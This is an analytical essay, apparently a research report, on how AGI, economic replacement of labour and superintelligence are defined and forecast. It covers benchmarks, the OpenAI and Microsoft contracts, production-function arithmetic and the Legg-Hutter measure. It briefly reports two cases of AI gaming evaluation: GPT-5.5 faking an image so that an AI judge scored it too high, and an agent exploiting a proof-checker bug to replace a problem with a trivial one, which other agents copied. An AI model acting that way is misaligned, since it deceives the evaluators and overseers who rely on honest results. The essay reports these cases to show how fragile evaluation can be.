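Developers can raise a score by training a system on the tasks or on close copies of them. The simplest defence is to keep the tasks secret, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240 projects. Its published scores seem to include the ten public projects, since they match whole numbers of projects out of 240 and not out of 230. Those ten could add at most about four percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to see whether a model can still answer them. Sarma and colleagues favour tests that add new questions every month, along with private question sets under strict access controls.

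Secrecy doesn't help if the judge is easy to fool. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then scored two newer models far too high, with 17.9% for GPT-5.5 (people gave 6.25%) and 18.8% for Opus 4.8 (people gave 8.33%). In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software. If developers trained systems against such a judge, they would reward convincing fakes. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is still useful for comparing them.

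### Using coverage in a forecast

Coverage works well for forecasts about a named test, such as when a system will reach 80% on the Remote Labor Index. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, which multiplied the odds of success by about 7. Reaching 80% would multiply them by another 21. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, that would take about a year from July 2026. If half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer time limits and bigger budgets, which can't keep increasing so fast, it would take about two years. Both estimates rest on two scores and a small number of successes, so a sensible forecast would be spread over several years.

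A given score is harder to interpret as evidence about AGI. No single person could do most of the projects on the index, because they span different professions, such as jewellery design, animation and musical arrangement. A typical office worker might complete almost none of the 240. A system that scores 16% could therefore be more versatile than any human, so forecasters shouldn't treat that score as proof that AGI is far away. A score of 80% would be much more informative, because the system would have to match specialists across dozens of trades. Such a system would meet most ability-based definitions of AGI, provided it could also learn and remember.

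High coverage is a much weaker guide to employment, because the remaining tasks can limit the value of automating the others. Brand and Burnham expect a system with full marks on these tests to change how people do digital jobs without replacing the workers, who would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. At the medical practice, a system with 70% coverage might save the doctor an hour a day and leave all three people employed.

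## Defining AGI by the replacement of human labour

If a system can do 70% of a medical practice's tasks and everyone there still has a job, a forecaster who cares about jobs could count jobs instead of tasks. Some definitions of AGI take roughly this approach, requiring AI to take over paid work, earn a stated amount of money or speed up economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude such effects because they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and they say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

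### OpenAI's charter and its contracts with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition mentions economic value but mainly tests ability, so a system could meet it in a laboratory before anyone had paid for its work. The charter doesn't specify the threshold for passing, which year's prices to use when valuing work, or whether physical work counts.

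That vagueness does little harm in a mission statement, but OpenAI also used the term in its contracts with Microsoft. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter.

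An agreement from 2023 reportedly added a profit threshold to OpenAI's definition of AGI. The news site The Information saw documents that put the threshold at about $100 billion, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive in profits. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" those profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as requiring the systems to actually generate them. An accountant could check whether the second condition had been met, but the first would require someone to estimate profits that the systems had not yet earned, and a company that wanted to claim AGI could supply an optimistic estimate.

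Even a definition based on profit depends heavily on how a company spends its money. A laboratory that spends all its extra income on computers could build extraordinary systems and never pass a profit test. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its sales would add up to $100 billion in about 18 months at the third quarter's rate, while its operating profits would take about 26 years to do so at the second quarter's rate.

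In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then instead of in 2030. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a confirmation that Microsoft had reason to oppose, so neither could be trusted to decide alone. But the companies did not announce how they would choose the panel, and The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI declined to give details. Anyone forecasting the verdict would have had to predict the views of unknown people.

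| Agreement | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's definition | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | The charter's definition, plus about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and research rights |
| April 2026 | None announced | Nothing announced |

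The panel arrangement seems to have lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman said in September that the term was no longer a trigger in the contract, which supports their inference.

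A day earlier, OpenAI had published new principles. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, they focus less on AGI than the company did in its early years and more on getting its technology to many people. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to update its positions as it learns more, so a forecaster who ties a question to a company's own definition should quote that definition in the question.

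### Remote workers and world output

The "drop-in remote worker" became a common standard after Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagined an AI that joins a company as a new employee would: it gets an account, reads old messages, asks colleagues questions and then works alone for weeks. Reeves's market uses a version in which an employer hiring for a remote job should prefer the AI. Sarma and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the AI must match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

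An AI that could do every remote job might still not meet OpenAI's definition. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. If physical work counts and wages measure economic value, those jobs fall just short of "most economically valuable work".

Other definitions are based on economic output instead of jobs. *Transformative AI*, a term that Holden Karnofsky introduced in 2016, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. World output has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. At 30% a year, it would double in less than three years.

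This version doesn't require a list of tasks or a view about what intelligence is. A collection of narrow systems would meet it if their combined effect were large enough, so it is useful for predicting when the world will change but not for deciding whether a general machine exists.

### How 90% automation can raise output a little or a lot

How much automation raises output depends on both the share of tasks automated and how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is below 1, a shortage of one task limits output even when the others are abundant. For example, automating a clinic's paperwork doesn't help much if the clinic still has only one doctor to examine patients.

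A standard way to write this is the constant-elasticity production function. Suppose the economy consists of N equally important tasks, and let xᵢ be the amount of task i that gets done, with today's amount set to 1. Output is

Y = [(1/N) · Σ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (average of 1/xᵢ)

Today every xᵢ is 1, so Y is 1. Now suppose AI makes 90% of the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/xᵢ falls to zero. If the people who used to do them stop working or stay where they are no longer needed, the other 10% of tasks continue as before:

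Y = 1 / (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = 10

If everyone moves to the remaining tasks instead, each of those gets ten times as much labour:

Y = 1 / (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/10) = 100

Output therefore rises tenfold in one case and a hundredfold in the other, even though the AI can do the same things in both. A lower σ reduces both figures.

| σ | Output if labour stays where it is | Output if all labour moves |
|---|---|---|
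| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 13 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 |

When σ is close to 0, the economy needs all tasks in nearly fixed proportions, so unlimited amounts of 90% of them add almost nothing to output until people move to the other 10%.

The hundredfold case also shows how economic definitions can contradict one another. Everyone still has a job, so a definition based on lost employment would not count the AI as AGI. Output has risen far more than it did in the industrial revolution, so the AI would count as transformative if the change happened quickly. The 90% of tasks that the AI does are now free, so at the new prices it does none of the economically valuable work.

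The speed of the change matters because transformative AI is usually defined by a growth rate. A hundredfold rise over 50 years averages less than 10% growth a year. To average 30%, the rise would have to take less than 18 years.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a perfect remote AI worker would raise output. If AI did for free the 46% of work that people can do from home, output would rise by a factor of 1.9 if labour stayed where it is, or 3.4 if all of it moved to physical work. Either gain would be enormous, but far from a hundredfold. The calculation leaves out the possibility that remote AI workers would design robots to do the physical work. It also leaves out the machines, energy and land that the remaining workers would need, which would reduce the gain.

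Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that where tasks are poor substitutes for one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hard to improve, and the automated part of the economy can become so cheap that its share of spending shrinks, as has happened with farming. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links" and find that they could make any acceleration from AI surprisingly gradual, even when machines do most tasks.

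All this assumes that some tasks remain for people. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), consider what happens to wages if AI takes over increasingly complex tasks. If there is always enough work that is too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start to fall before that point.

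Pascual Restrepo goes further in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) and assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, computers take over all the work that growth depends on, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. But people may go on doing less essential work because using computers for it isn't worthwhile, so an AI that could replace everyone need not put everyone out of work.

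### What the economic indicators showed in 2026

Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). It more than doubled in the second quarter and rose by 47% in the third, a slowdown that Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) also points out. At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be about $68 billion, or roughly 0.06% of world output. Hilton's extrapolation started from 0.01% for all AI companies together.

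Anthropic suggests a more relevant comparison in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*, the company estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Anthropic's revenue is about 0.17% of that. This is not the share of knowledge work that Claude has taken over, because a programmer who uses Claude to work faster may pay the same subscription as a company that uses it to replace the programmer. Revenue also understates the work replaced wherever AI is cheaper than people, which is a problem for Hilton's extrapolation too.

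The filing shows what replacement can look like inside one company. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Over the previous year, the number of employees grew by about 170%, to some 5,300. AI took over most of one task while the company hired thousands of people. But revenue grew much faster than the workforce, so Anthropic had only about a fifth as many employees per dollar of sales as a year earlier. Some of that drop came from a popular product and much higher spending on computers, so it can't all be counted as labour saved.

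**Adoption.** The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The question stayed the same over that period, and a change of wording could easily have moved the answer by more than four points. The survey is official and frequent, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write a sign counts as a user just as an insurer that has automated its claims department does.

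If employers stop hiring before they start dismissing people, the effects of AI should appear first among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks.

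The same 19% gap would appear if employment in exposed jobs stayed level while the comparison group grew by 23%, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Causes other than AI are possible, since software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and higher interest rates later discouraged hiring. This is still the closest of the four indicators to a measure of replacement, and the researchers did not find the gap across the whole workforce.

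MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The production function offers one explanation. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release, σ is 0.5, and AI multiplies the amount of coding by 2.8 while everything else stays the same. Releases then rise by about 30%:

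Y = 1 / (0.36/2.8 + 0.64) ≈ 1.30

The 36% is chosen to fit the result, so this doesn't test the theory. It does show that the finding can be explained by people still having to decide what to build, check it and release it. The downloads suggest that users' limited time for new software is another constraint. A coding benchmark would have recorded the 180%, while a definition based on economic effect depends on what happens after the code is written.

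### From "could replace" to "has replaced"

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often conflate: an AI first has some capability, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. The first may happen inside a company without outsiders knowing. "Could replace most workers" describes the first event, while "has replaced most workers" requires at least the second.

Machines can be able to do a job long before they replace the people who do it. Inventors built automatic telephone switches around 1890, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began introducing them widely only around 1920 and finished in 1978. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute much of the delay to the ties between operators' work and the rest of the company's business. A question about whether machines could connect calls would have resolved decades before one about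 whether they had replaced the operators.

The choice of threshold can change when a forecast resolves by many years, even if the technology stays the same. If 10% of the employers who still use people for some task switch to AI each year, about half will have switched after six and a half years, and 90% after 22 years. A question that requires AI to have replaced "most" of the workers would therefore resolve about 15 years earlier than one that requires "nearly all".

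Aschenbrenner expected drop-in workers to spread faster than this. A company has to rebuild its procedures around earlier systems, but a drop-in worker can use the existing ones. That is a good reason not to apply the telephone company's 60 years directly to AI. But an employer would still have to trust the system with money and customers, and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

Law and custom can preserve jobs even after machines do the main task. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968, yet each still has an operator in the cab, who works the doors and takes over if something goes wrong. A law that reserved diagnosis for human doctors would have the same effect. Conversely, employers sometimes cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work, and discover later that it can't. A "has replaced" definition might then be met, at least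 for a while, before a "could replace" definition.

New jobs complicate the count further. Feigenbaum and Gross found that switching machines eliminated most jobs for young telephone operators, but that later generations of young women were about as likely to have work as earlier ones, partly because offices and restaurants were hiring. Forecasters who ask about "jobs replaced by AI" therefore have to choose between counting the jobs lost in an occupation and measuring the change in total employment, which in this case barely changed.

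Falling prices affect the definitions differently. If companies spend $100 million a year on translation, and AI then lets them translate twice as much for $1 million, translation sales fall by 99% even though output doubles. National statisticians try to separate prices from quantities, so a measure of real output can in principle record the gain, while a measure of AI companies' revenue can't. In practice, prices and quantities are hard to separate when a product is new, free or much better than the one it replaces.

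### Whether the economy is harder to game than a benchmark

Supporters of economic definitions can accept all these problems and still argue that benchmarks are worse. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, but they can't train it on payroll records that don't exist yet. Customers spend their own money and usually notice when the work is bad. The economy also includes the tacit and social work that test designers leave out. If an AI had taken over half of all office work, it would have shown either that it can do this tacit and social work or that such work matters less than people thought.

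This argument is strong for official totals such as employment and national output, but weaker for numbers that companies publish about themselves. Directions on Microsoft describes a deal in which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy a large amount of computing capacity that uses Amazon's chips. Amazon's own investment could then fund some of its sales of AI computing. A company that lays off staff because sales are poor may also prefer to attribute the layoffs to AI, which sounds better to shareholders.

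Hardly anyone can manipulate the official totals to affect how a forecast is scored, but the totals respond to recessions, wars, interest rates and changes in the retirement age, and they don't show which job losses AI caused. They are also published only after the jobs have been lost. Sarma and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for some purposes, such as workforce policy, which governments can adjust in response to observed job losses. But a system that could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous before it replaced any workers, and the researchers want safety and security measures to follow evidence about capabilities instead.

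### What public statistics can settle

Definitions based on whether AI has replaced human labour are much easier to settle than those based on whether it could. The table uses American sources where no good worldwide data series exists.

| Claim | Public series | Usual delay | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | None | None | Everything, until someone tests AI on a weighted list of tasks |
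| An AI company has earned $100 billion in profit | Accounts that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission | About six weeks after a quarter, two or three months after a year | Which measure of profit counts |
| An AI could do any remote job | None | None | Whether employers would prefer it |
| AI has replaced most remote workers | The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly household survey | A few weeks | Whether AI caused the fall, and which occupations count as remote |
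| People have lost most of their share of income | The same bureau's quarterly figures on labour's share of output | Five or six weeks | Whether AI caused the fall |
| World output grew by 30% in a year | Estimates from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank | Four to seven months, with revisions for years | Whether AI caused the growth |

Forecasters can see a company's accounts only if the company has chosen to publish them. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and published one only in October. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, so forecasters who wanted its revenue figures had to rely on its own statements and on leaks. A question about profits should also specify operating profit or net profit. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, but most of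 it came from changes in the value of securities that investors can convert into shares, and had little to do with selling AI.

Because many of these series are revised, a question should name which version counts, such as the first published estimate. A question can also combine two series, so that a fall in employment is less likely to have a cause other than AI. About 80% of Americans aged 25 to 54 have had jobs in recent years, and even in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the figure was about 70%. A forecaster could ask whether this share will average less than 60% in some calendar year in which real output per person reaches a record. A recession or a war might reduce employment that far, but would be unlikely to raise output at the same time.

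If the question resolved yes, that would be strong evidence that machines had replaced a great deal of human labour. A no would be much harder to interpret, because it would be the result both if AI had stalled and, in Restrepo's world, if machines could do everything but most people kept working at jobs that growth no longer depended on.

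## Defining superintelligence

A superintelligence has to be far better than people, but the best-known definitions differ on how much better, at what, and compared with whom. Employment and output figures might one day show that machines have replaced most workers, but this would not prove that the machines were superintelligent, because they could replace workers by being as good as people and cheaper.

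### What the main definitions would count

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, he pointed out, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. That conclusion depends on the word "all", because a machine that surpassed people at most intellectual activities might be no better than they are at designing machines.

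Nick Bostrom's definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is slightly less demanding. Business Today quotes it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans across virtually all domains". A machine that far outperformed humans at everything except telling jokes could meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Almost 65,000 people signed it soon after its release. A note below the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers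 and artists call for a prohibition*, requires it to outperform all humans on only *most* cognitive tasks and specifies no margin. A law using the press release's definition could therefore ban a system that the note's definition would allow. "All humans" is ambiguous, since it could mean each person separately or everyone working together.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sets a specific margin in its later forecasting model. At virtually all cognitive tasks, a superintelligence must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. In chess, for example, if the median professional has a rating of 2,500 and the best player has 2,850, a superintelligence needs a rating of 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550.

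Most tasks have no such scale, and some have a ceiling. If the median translator gets 90% of sentences right and the best gets 97%, a superintelligence would need to get 111% right. Good's definition has a similar problem. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can far surpass people at it. A sensible reading of either definition leaves out tasks on which people have little room to improve.

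Genewein and colleagues give the most demanding definition in their Google DeepMind report of June 2026. They require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The AI has to beat them reliably, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Limiting the experts to 2010 technology stops them from winning by building a superintelligence themselves.

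They also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improves its results, which extends the "Solved Axiom" from mathematics to everything. They decided against this, partly because people who use AI well might keep improving the results of even a very powerful system, so the bar could be much higher.

| Definition | Compared with | Range | Margin |
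|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Bostrom | Humans | Virtually all domains | "Greatly" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, note | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |
| Press release for the statement | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Not stated |
| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the median professional and the best |
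| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks and domains | Better results in about a tenth of the time |

Suppose a system is far better than the best person in every profession at every part of their job, but can't design an airliner as well as Boeing's whole workforce. It would meet Good's and Bostrom's definitions but not DeepMind's. However, its owner could run many copies, and Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of them. A forecasting question that compares AI with organisations should therefore specify how many copies may work together and how much they may cost.

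The American government has used the term differently since September 2026, when President Trump suggested that "super intelligence" should replace "artificial intelligence". Business Today reports that the new term is supposed to expand or replace the legal definition of AI, but that the administration had not defined it by the end of that month. Used this way, the term names a field rather than a level of ability. The existing legal definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and would include a spam filter. A forecasting question about whether the government will announce a "super intelligence" could therefore resolve yes without any advance in AI's abilities.

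### The Legg-Hutter measure

All these definitions compare machines with people. The Legg-Hutter measure, from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), avoids this by adding up an agent's results across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

As before, V is the reward agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment answers each action with an observation and a reward, such as a game where the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns money when it is right. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program length.

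Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and about one in a million. A specialist that earned the full reward in the 20-bit environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.000001. A simple learner that earned rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would score 0.0875, roughly 90,000 times as much. By the same reasoning, *Universal Intelligence* concludes that the chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

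The measure gives every agent a single number, so in theory it can rank any two agents, even if both are far beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe a continuum that starts below the median human, passes through AGI and superintelligence, and ends at AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible score. They don't say which scores mark AGI and superintelligence, which is fine for a general discussion, but a forecaster would need those thresholds.

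No computer can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest description of an environment, researchers would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones will eventually finish. Researchers can set upper limits on K by finding short descriptions, but they can't always know whether a shorter one exists.

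K also depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of language can completely change how agents rank. *Universal Intelligence* had treated this dependence as a small problem, because a program that translates between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one opening action leads to the maximum reward forever and another leads to no reward forever. If a contrived language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, an agent that happens to open with the right action scores above 0.999, while even a clever agent scores below 0.001 if it opens with the wrong one. With a suitable language, even an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but they knew of no successful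 way to define a natural one.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weights because they know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. The weights can't all be equal, since a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments, but this doesn't show that simplicity should decide which environments get more.

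An agent can also perform well on average but poorly in the world we live in. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard warns against riding in a car driven by the ideal agent, because it doesn't start with the knowledge about Earth that Google's driving software has. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would first give the ideal agent the same training data. They accept that a specialised system might still do better on a particular set of tests.

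### SuperARC

Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues designed the SuperARC test around one part of this theory, the search for short programs that explain data. A program that captures the rule behind a sequence can also predict how the sequence continues, while one that merely repeats the sequence cannot. For example, the rule 2k gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10. *Universal Intelligence* points out that the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but then 58. Most people would choose the shorter rule.

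The SuperARC test generates tasks at chosen levels of complexity, so its designers can keep making harder ones after AI passes the human level. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that researchers tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models on finding the rules behind data and on predicting and generating short sequences. The models generally produced only programs that print the original data, and newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The researchers concluded that developers were training models to do well on tests designed around people, and that progress would require combining language models with symbolic reasoning.

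Printing the data isn't always a failure. In Python, `print(2,4,6,8)` has 14 characters, while `print(*range(2,9,2))`, which uses the rule, has 20. For the first 50 even numbers, the version with the rule needs 22 characters and the list needs 153. The shortest program for a very short sequence can therefore be one that lists the numbers without using the rule, and which program is shortest depends on the language. Printing is evidence of poor reasoning only if the test corrects for this or uses longer sequences.

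The published results also come from models released in early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about the systems that produced the proofs of 2026. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil says that the researchers who expected general intelligence to come from more data and pattern matching were more right than he had believed. He attributes recent mathematical successes to symbolic systems connected to the language models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad without tools. Zenil also founded a company that applies what it calls superintelligence to healthcare, so he has a financial interest in how people define the word.

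His own definition requires a superintelligence to be "flawless" at abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. Taken literally, this rules out every computer, because no program can find the shortest description of every sequence. A forecaster could still use SuperARC by naming a score on a particular edition, but a high score would be evidence of skill at finding patterns, not of other abilities such as negotiating a contract.

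### Measuring beyond the best humans

On most tests, people write the questions and the answers, so a system can't score above 100%, however far it surpasses them. SuperARC avoids this limit. Tests like GDPval, in which judges compare two pieces of work, can understate how often an AI's work is better, because judges make mistakes. Suppose an AI's economic plans are always better than an expert's, but judges recognise this only 60% of the time and otherwise choose the expert's. The AI wins 60% of the comparisons, the same as if its plans were better only 60% of the time and the judges never made a mistake.

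Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the lack of good tests above the human level. They think no one has yet worked out how to design a finite, practical test of *general* superhuman intelligence. Several partial methods exist, suited to different kinds of work.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring large numbers or proving open conjectures in Lean. A group could publish 100 formal statements that nobody has proved, give the system a month, and count the proofs. No judge would have to follow the reasoning. Predictions are also easy to check, because anyone can compare a sealed list of forecasts with what happened a year later.

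This method leaves out a great deal of work, including most of what a shop manager or a diplomat does. The checker also has to be sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and some of the others copied the trick.

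For work that people can do and judge, a tester can hold the quality fixed and compare time or cost:

speed ratio = time the best human team needs ÷ time the AI needs

If a team takes 300 days to design a bridge that meets a set of requirements, and an AI takes three, the ratio of human time to AI time is 100. A high ratio shows very little if the requirements are easy to meet. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies thousands of times faster than any accountant. If no human team can meet the requirements, the ratio is undefined, and the tester can say only that the AI did something people couldn't.

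Nobody is likely to run the comparison that DeepMind's definition describes, because paying 20,000 experts $200,000 a year for ten years would cost $40 billion for a single problem. One cheaper substitute would be to train a system only on material from before 2010, give it a year, and compare its results with what a whole scientific field achieved between 2010 and 2020. Researchers would have to keep every later discovery out of the training data, and the system would still have to wait for experiments, but this would test whether it can form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a current model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity.

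Contests can extend a scale far above the human level without any human judges, provided that fixed rules decide the winner. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 400 points above the best human should score about 91% against that person. A newer program that scores 91% against the first one is rated another 400 points higher and should score 99% against the human. Researchers can repeat this comparison with newer programs for as long as programs improve. The same approach could work for computer security, with one system attacking and another defending, or for trading in a simulated market.

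But the prediction about the human can be wrong, because a program that beats other programs may have a weakness that they never exploit. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that was much stronger than the best professionals in normal play. Another program had found the weakness, and Pelrine learned to exploit it and played the games without a computer's help. A contest should therefore include opponents who have time to study the system for weaknesses. Where judges decide the winner, as in a debate, the result may measure persuasiveness more than truth.

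### Whether superintelligence in one domain counts

A system that could do all of mathematics better than anyone (Siegel's grade) but could do nothing else would meet none of the definitions in the table. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that are superhuman in a single domain, such as AlphaGo. The system would also score low on the Legg-Hutter measure if it couldn't act sensibly in simple environments unrelated to proofs.

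Zenil's definition comes closest to counting mathematical ability alone as superintelligence. A total mathematical superintelligence could do extremely well on SuperARC because it would be so good at finding short programs, even if it couldn't run a shop. People who say "mathematical superintelligence" are usually clear about what they mean, but a forecast of "superintelligence" without the adjective is a much larger claim.

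A system that was perfect at mathematics and nothing else would cover only one of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, but that share depends on how the list divides up the domains. The standard classification of mathematical research has 63 top-level subjects. If a list counted each of them separately and added ten other fields, the same system would cover 63 of the 73 entries, or 86%. Nobody would write that list in good faith, but programmers could easily write one that favours software in the same way.

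Suppose a fair list has 100 equally important domains, and a system far exceeds the best humans in 85 of them. The system is superintelligent if the definition requires "most" domains, but not if it requires "all", or "nearly all" in the sense of at least 95. A system with uneven abilities could meet one of these standards but not another for a long time, so people could agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

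A definition that requires far exceeding the best humans in "all" domains also becomes stricter as the list of domains gets longer. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of meeting this standard in each domain, and the domains are independent. Its chance of meeting it in every domain is 37% for 100 domains, but only about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. Real abilities are correlated, which makes the difference smaller, but a question that uses "all" should still include the list.

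Which domains a system falls short in can matter more than how many. A system that fell short only in judging wine and writing comic verse could change the world about as much as one that did everything. If it fell short in designing AI systems, Good's argument that it would build even better machines would no longer apply. The "amnesia" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be another serious gap. A question that requires "nearly all" domains can therefore name the few that must be included.

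## How the definition changes the predicted date

After forecasters choose which domains, which humans and what margin a definition requires, they still have to predict when a system will meet it. Surveying similar people about different milestones can show how much the predicted date depends on the definition.

### The AI Impacts surveys

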